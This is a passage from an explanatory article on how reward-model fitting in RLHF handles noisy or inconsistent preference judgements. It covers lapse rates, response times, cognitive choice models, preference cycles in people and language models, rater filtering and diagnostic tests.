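The method still assumes something about noise, because Plackett-Luce fixes how often a weaker preference should outrank a stronger one. If the times always ranked the preferences perfectly, the fit would keep widening the gaps, as Bradley-Terry does with a rater who never makes mistakes.

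Kaufmann and colleagues first ran simulations with known rewards. Each group had a random response speed, and about 8% of choices were wrong in the noisy settings. Over 100 runs, ResponseRank matched Bradley-Terry fitting using 61–83% as much data. Shuffling the response times removed much of the benefit, so the improvement came largely from the times. A method that assumed one formula for everyone's response times did worse than Bradley-Terry because it ignored the differences in speed.

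ResponseRank's estimated gap sizes correlated more strongly with the true sizes than Bradley-Terry's did. But correlation can miss moderate distortions. In the running coin-toss example, the distorted Bradley-Terry gaps still have a correlation above 0.99 with the true gaps.

The results on real data were mixed. MultiPref contains judgements by 227 crowdworkers on responses to 5,323 prompts, with four people judging each pair. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models with three signals of strength and averaged the results over 30 runs. On RewardBench 2, a newer version of the earlier test, ranking pairs by the level of agreement among the four raters improved the score by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley-Terry, and matched Bradley-Terry's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. Using each rater's own label of "slight" or "clear" improved on Bradley-Terry by only 0.6 points, which could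 easily be chance (p = 0.41).

Agreement between raters is a form of choice share, so the best result is better evidence for collecting several answers per pair than for measuring strength separately. Agreement can also mislead, as other choice shares can, when raters miss the same error.

Response times did poorly on MultiPref, even within groups based on rater and length. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the task caused this. Raters also had to report how strong their preference was, judge the responses on several qualities and give reasons, so the recorded times covered much more than the choice. A study that timed only the choice, before asking raters for anything else, would be a fairer test.

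## How do the methods perform when the error model is wrong?

A richer error model can improve on Bradley-Terry fitting even when it is only partly right, but it can also do worse. In the running example, 10% of answers are coin tosses. The table shows the rewards a researcher would get from unlimited answers about all three pairs if they set the lapse rate in advance instead of estimating it.

| Assumed lapse rate | A | B | C | B's position between C and A |
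|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (Bradley-Terry) | 2.92 | 2.11 | 0 | 72% |
| 5% | 3.37 | 2.46 | 0 | 73% |
| 10% (correct) | 4 | 3 | 0 | 75% |
| 15% | 5.27 | 4.19 | 0 | 80% |

When the true lapse rate is 10%, assuming 5% gives rewards closer to the truth than Bradley-Terry, which ignores lapses. Assuming 15% is off by the same amount, but it puts B further from its true position than Bradley-Terry does. If 15% of answers were coin tosses, no option could win more than 92.5% of the time. A actually beats C 93.4% of the time, so the fit widens the gaps between rewards to bring its predicted win rate as close to that as possible. All of these fits rank the options correctly, and counting inconsistent comparisons would find the same order without assuming a lapse rate.

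### Small mistakes in the model, large mistakes in the reward

Two earlier papers studied the effects of a wrong error model more generally. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan simulated people with systematic planning biases. Treating these people as merely noisy could give worse estimates of the reward than ignoring their behaviour. But when the researchers modelled the bias correctly, they could learn more about the reward from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one. Similarly, comparisons whose errors follow a known pattern reveal the gaps between rewards as well as their order.

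In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan proved that a very small error in the model of the person can, in the worst case, cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. They also found conditions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model, and they checked their results on control tasks with simulated and human data.

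A single pair illustrates both results. A small change in the choice share p changes the fitted gap by 1/(p(1 − p)) times as much. If raters have a 1% lapse rate that the model omits, a true gap of 1 is fitted as 0.99, but a true gap of 8 is fitted as 5.2, even though the lapses change that share by only half a percentage point. If every share lies between 5% and 95%, the multiplier is at most about 21, so an error of one percentage point in the share changes the gap by at most about 0.21.

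Later work tests particular error models, including one from cognitive science and one that uses a language model to look for biased answers.

### A cognitive model of choice

People's choices between two options can depend on what else is on offer. *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model of Preferential Choice* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which 70% of people choose a trip to Paris and 30% a trip to London, both with free coffee. Adding a third option, London without coffee, raises the share choosing London with coffee to 40%. Bradley-Terry can't produce this increase, because adding an option to its formula lowers the share of every existing option.

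Their model assumes that people have only a noisy impression of how good each option is. They also compare options one feature at a time, judging which is higher or whether they are about equal, and sometimes get this wrong. They then combine both kinds of evidence and choose the option with the highest expected reward. London with coffee is clearly at least as good as London without it on every feature, which counts as evidence in its favour. Calculating the choice probabilities exactly would take too long, so the researchers trained neural networks to approximate them and called the result the Computationally Rational Choice Surrogate (CRCS).

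A simpler alternative, the Linear Context Logit (LCL), extends Bradley-Terry by letting the weight on each feature depend on the average features of the options shown. De Peuter and colleagues also combined the two models into LC-CRCS. The table gives each model's total loss (negative log-likelihood) on held-out human choices, where lower is better.

| Choices | Bradley-Terry | LCL | CRCS | LC-CRCS |
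|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three hotels | 573 | 553 | 536 | 536 |
| Two voting districts | 3,432 | 3,305 | 3,371 | 3,276 |
| Six cars | 7,414 | 7,290 | 7,322 | 7,345 |
| Three rental properties | 103,669 | 100,683 | 100,450 | 99,147 |

CRCS reduced the Bradley-Terry loss by 1.2% to 6.5%. It did worse than LCL on districts and cars, although the difference on cars could be due to chance (p > 0.2). The combined model also did worse than LCL on cars. De Peuter and colleagues suspect the car data contained too few sets of options to train the neural networks well. A third competing model, which assumed people look only at the most noticeable features, did no better than Bradley-Terry on any of the four datasets.

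In the district study, LCL predicted participants' choices better than CRCS did, but recovered a much worse ranking of the districts. Some participants had also ranked six larger sets of districts by compactness. De Peuter and colleagues compared these rankings with the ones implied by each fitted reward, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.16 for Bradley-Terry, 0.29 for LCL, 0.62 for CRCS and 0.53 for LC-CRCS.

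A little algebra suggests one reason. Suppose two options have a single feature, with values x and y, and LCL gives it a weight of w + a(x + y)/2. The predicted gap is then

(w + a(x + y)/2) × (x − y) = (wx + ax²/2) − (wy + ay²/2).

An ordinary reward of wx + ax²/2 would give the same gap with no context effect. When people only see two options, LCL can therefore attribute part of the true reward to context, and a ranking based on w alone will leave that part out.

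CRCS's advantage in recovering rankings may be smaller than it looks. The researchers report p < 0.001, but their test can't give a p-value below about 0.016 with six sets of districts, so they probably counted repeated fits of the same data as separate evidence. They also had to constrain the extra parameters of LCL and CRCS to get sensible rankings, and for CRCS they did this using their own prior knowledge of the model.

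CRCS had a clearer advantage when data were scarce. In a test that revealed up to 25 answers from each of 75 people, it predicted the remaining choices better than LCL and Bradley-Terry from the first answer onwards. De Peuter and colleagues also recovered known rewards in three simulated design tasks, but they generated the choices with CRCS itself, so the simulations don't show how well it recovers rewards when people choose in some other way.

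### Lowering the assumed rationality of biased answers

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but gives each answer its own rationality β, the inverse of the noise scale. A language model acting as judge estimates the probability D that the chosen response reflects a cognitive bias, such as judging a detailed story more likely than a simpler one that it includes. The method then sets

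β = 1/(1 + e^(−k(θ − D))),

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β reaches one half, and k controls how quickly it falls. With k at 10 and θ at 0.5, an answer with a D of 0.1 gets a β of 0.98, and an answer with a D of 0.9 gets 0.02.

The researchers tested this on about 29,000 questions designed to trigger 29 kinds of bias. They simulated the labels instead of collecting them from raters, marking the biased response as the winner three times out of four. They trained a reward model on these labels, used it to train a language model, and measured how often the language model answered correctly.

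| Share of labels favouring the biased response | Fixed β of 1 | Adjusted β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 in 4 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 in 6 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The same language model scored 42.4% before this training. When three in four labels were biased, the two methods differed by about 1.5 standard deviations. On a smaller set of questions, the adjusted method scored 49.2% and the baselines scored 9–10%. The test set there had only 21 questions, so the adjusted method's improvement over the untrained model could be due to chance.

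These effects are large, but the baselines were unlikely to correct the bias. Changing a fixed β changes only the unit of reward. If the biased response wins three times out of four, a β of 1 gives it a reward advantage of 1.1, and a β of 0.1 gives it an advantage of 11. Counting inconsistent comparisons follows the majority, so it would also favour the biased response. The adjusted method did better because the judge supplied extra information about which answers were wrong. A fairer baseline would use the judge to remove or reverse suspicious labels. The adjusted method raised accuracy by over 80 percentage points where the judge detected the bias more than 85% of the time, but by at most 1 point where the judge did little better than chance.

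The adjusted formula also can't describe how raters choose, because its probabilities don't add up to 100%. With the β values above, three biased answers and one unbiased answer give a fitted gap of 3.6 in favour of the correct response. The formula then gives a 97% probability of choosing the correct response and a 48% probability of choosing the biased one, a total of 145%, because β depends on the answer itself. In a real error model with positive β, raters would choose the better response more than half the time, so three biased answers out of four would be unlikely. The method is therefore closer to weighting comparisons, as developers do with strongly labelled ones.

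### Are a language model's contradictions random?

All the fitted models discussed so far treat at least some inconsistency as random. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this assumption on seven language models. Each language model compared every pair within four sets of 50: jokes, people in moral dilemmas about a runaway car, cities by population, and isotopes by half-life.

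If every option has one reward, and the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option, the choices must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, A's share against C must be at least as large as each of those two shares, because the reward gap between A and C is at least as wide as the other two gaps. The running example passes this test, since A beats C 93.4% of the time and the other two shares are 70.8% and 90.7%. It fails the cycle-sum test described earlier because that test requires a logistic curve, while strong stochastic transitivity allows any curve that is the same for every pair.

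Chawla and colleagues measured how far each language model's choices broke the condition and compared this with choices simulated from a single ranking plus random noise. In nearly every case, the real choices broke it by more than chance would explain. The result held at the 5% level when they kept the question's wording and the order of the options fixed. One model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

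They propose that each language model switches between several rankings. To test this, they fitted a mixture of Bradley-Terry models, each with its own lapse rate, and predicted the choices on pairs left out of the fit. The mixture matched or beat a single Bradley-Terry model in most cases. Even factual questions sometimes needed several rankings. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings but 41st in its main one.

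However, several rankings can't explain every violation of the condition. OLMo 3 7B's choices between isotopes violated it by more than most others in the study, yet fitting the mixture gave only one ranking. Uneven noise could also cause a violation. If A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time and A beats C only 75% of the time, no shared curve fits, but the ranking A, B, C still agrees with every majority, and counting would recover it. The test therefore rejects a single ranking with independent, identically distributed noise, but it doesn't rule out a single ranking with other kinds of noise.

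### Are people's contradictions random?

Psychologists have argued over the same question in people. In 1969, Amos Tversky reported that some people's choices between gambles formed real cycles. Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober reanalysed his results in 2011 and found them compatible with a mixture of rankings. In their model, a person draws a ranking at random for each choice and follows it without error. In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, Birnbaum (2011) agrees that the evidence for cycles is weak but objects to testing the model with choice shares. The table shows two hypothetical people who each judge the same three pairs 100 times.

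| Answers in one round | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking A, B, C | 33 | 0 |
| Ranking C, A, B | 33 | 0 |
| Ranking B, C, A | 34 | 0 |
| Cycle: A over B, B over C, C over A | 0 | 66 |
| The reverse cycle | 0 | 34 |

Person 1 and Person 2 both choose A over B in about two-thirds of rounds, and they choose B over C and C over A about as often. Within a round, Person 1's answers never form a cycle, while Person 2's always do. Because their choice shares are almost identical, researchers can tell them apart only by keeping the answers from each round together.

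Birnbaum's model assumes that a person has fixed preferences within a round of questions and makes independent errors. If the error rate for a question is e, a person asked it twice in the same round will give different answers with probability 2e(1 − e). A reversal rate of 18% therefore implies an error rate of 10%, and this calculation requires no assumption about rewards or rankings.

Birnbaum compared the two models by reanalysing data from 327 people who had answered ten questions about gambles twice. On one question, 78% gave the same answer both times, compared with the 55% expected if the two answers had been independent. Chi-square tests rejected independent answers on all ten questions (the smallest statistic was 76.8, with a cut-off of 6.6) but didn't reject independent errors on any (the largest was 3.7). The estimated error rates ranged from 4% to 13%, so a single lapse rate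 for every question would have been wrong.

Because this result comes from pooling people, stable differences between them are enough to produce it, so it doesn't show that one person's repeated answers depend on each other. To test for that dependence, Birnbaum used data from Regenwetter's group, in which 18 people each went through 20 rounds. For 15 of them, answers from rounds further apart tended to match less closely, which suggests that their preferences drifted. Regenwetter's group had put other questions between the repeats to make the answers independent, but this apparently wasn't enough.

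Birnbaum concludes that most people have one consistent ranking but sometimes make choices that don't match it by mistake, and estimates that only about 1% had a real cycle in one set of three choices. For reward learning, stable differences between raters and drift in their preferences may matter more than cycles. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that majority votes and Bradley-Terry fitting approach the intended target if every label is a noisy sample of the same stable preference. If raters' preferences change with tiredness or practice, more labels will give a more precise average of the changing preferences, which may not be what the developer wanted.

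### Removing inconsistent raters

Developers could respond to inconsistency by removing the least consistent raters. Ghafouri and colleagues found that this flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts, though their raters scored single prompts from 0 to 100 rather than comparing pairs. In the abstract, they describe the 13.2-point change in average ratings as an effect of filtering, but in the results section they give it as the difference between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the raters.

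Some of the inconsistencies are hard to justify. One person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Age, politics and other traits explained little of the inconsistency, so developers couldn't screen for it in advance.

The scale may partly explain why the more consistent raters judged prompts to be more harmful. Someone who scores every prompt 100 never gives two similar prompts different scores, so that person counts as perfectly consistent on this measure. Removing inconsistent raters would raise the average score even if the remaining raters had paid no attention to the prompts.

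Filtering can also remove people whose preferences are mild. Suppose 85% of raters slightly prefer A and choose it 60% of the time, while 15% strongly prefer B and choose it 95% of the time. A wins 52% of comparisons. If the developer asks everyone twice and removes those who change their answer, the first group loses about half its members and the second about a tenth. A then wins 47% of new comparisons among the remaining raters, although nobody was careless. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering leads to better reward models.

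### Training raters to fit the model

Developers can also train people to make comparisons the way the model assumes, rather than changing the model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) tested this with comparisons between short routes in a simple driving game. A route lost one point for each move, gained one for each coin, and gained 50 for reaching the goal. One model assumes that people compare the points earned along each route, known as the partial return. Another assumes that they compare regret, which is how far each route falls short of the best possible decisions. A route that collects a coin but heads away from the goal can be better by partial return and worse by regret.

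The researchers taught everyone the scoring rules, so they knew the true reward. They then showed some people the points or regret for each route, trained others to calculate these values, and changed only the wording of the question for a third group.

| Change | Target | Did answers fit the target better? | Did the learned reward improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | Points | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
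| Showing the number | Regret | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Training, same game | Points | Yes (p < 0.01) | No, it got worse |
| Training, same game | Regret | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Points | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | No clear change | Yes |
| New question | Points | Slightly (p < 0.05) | Yes |
| New question | Regret | Not significantly | Yes |

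The last column is based on comparing learning curves by eye, not on a statistical test. Each condition had only 9 or 10 people, except when the researchers showed people the number. Their tests also treated each person's roughly 50 answers as independent, so the p-values are probably too small.

In a version of the game with random outcomes, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where each path was likely to lead. The question significantly shifted answers towards the regret model, which wasn't the model they were targeting. A developer who didn't know the true reward might not notice that a question had shifted answers towards the wrong model.

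One objection is that training may change what the answers measure. The researchers want to change how people express a reward without changing the reward itself, and fixed scoring rules let them separate the two. But people who rate chatbot responses bring their own values. If a developer trains them to judge only immediate usefulness, the raters' answers may fit the model well because they have stopped expressing concerns about later harm. The result for training on points also shows that a better fit doesn't guarantee a better reward. The researchers attribute this failure to an identification problem in the points model.

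Training raters is easier to defend when it explains the task, such as how to check a fact, than when it tells them how to weigh one quality against another. The distinction isn't sharp, though, because even the wording of a question can affect which qualities raters consider.

### Checks on real data

A developer can check the error model by asking some questions twice. This requires recording who gave each answer, but *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* notes that rater IDs are often missing or unreliable. With 200 repeated answers and a reversal rate of 18%, Birnbaum's formula gives an error rate of 10%, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. If raters agree with themselves much more often than with each other, they probably have stable differences. If agreement falls as the time between repeats grows, their preferences are probably drifting. Repeated questions won't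 reveal an error that a rater makes every time.

It helps to measure held-out likelihood as well as accuracy, because accuracy depends only on the predicted winner. In the running example, the Bradley-Terry fit and the correct model are each right 85% of the time. Their likelihoods differ, but so slightly that the difference would take about 6,000 held-out answers to reach twice its standard error.

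Leaving out whole pairs is a more sensitive test. If a researcher fits Bradley-Terry to A against B and B against C, the model predicts that A will beat C 96.0% of the time, but the true figure is 93.4%. A few hundred answers about A and C would reveal the error if the researcher knew the other two shares accurately. But a good likelihood doesn't guarantee the right reward, as the comparison of LCL and CRCS on voting districts showed. Separate evidence, such as rankings that the fit didn't use, can help.

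Researchers can test whether a model recovers known rewards. They choose a set of rewards, simulate as many answers to each pair as the real data contains, and fit the model to those answers. If the model can't recover the chosen rewards from answers that follow its assumptions, the real data probably can't identify the rewards either. Chawla and colleagues found that their mixture model recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five. This casts doubt on their estimate of 4.9 rankings for DeepSeek-R1 14B's moral choices.

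The researcher should then simulate answers with a different error model, as Conte and Hey did for choices between gambles. In the running example, a simulation with coin tosses would show that Bradley-Terry shrinks the gaps unevenly. This would be much clearer from the ratios between gaps than from a correlation.

**Test for cycles.** Different tests rule out different models.

| Test | What a clear failure rules out | Running example |
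|---|---|---|
| Do the majorities form a cycle? | Any single ranking that most answers follow on every pair | Passes |
| Do the shares satisfy strong stochastic transitivity? | One reward with one shared noise curve | Passes |
| Do the log-odds sum to zero around each cycle? | An exact Bradley-Terry reward | Fails |

Small samples produce cycles by chance, so the researcher should compare the result with data simulated from the model under test and, where possible, test each rater separately. Most preference datasets have only one comparison per prompt, so developers would first have to take at least three responses to the same prompt and collect several judgments of each pair.
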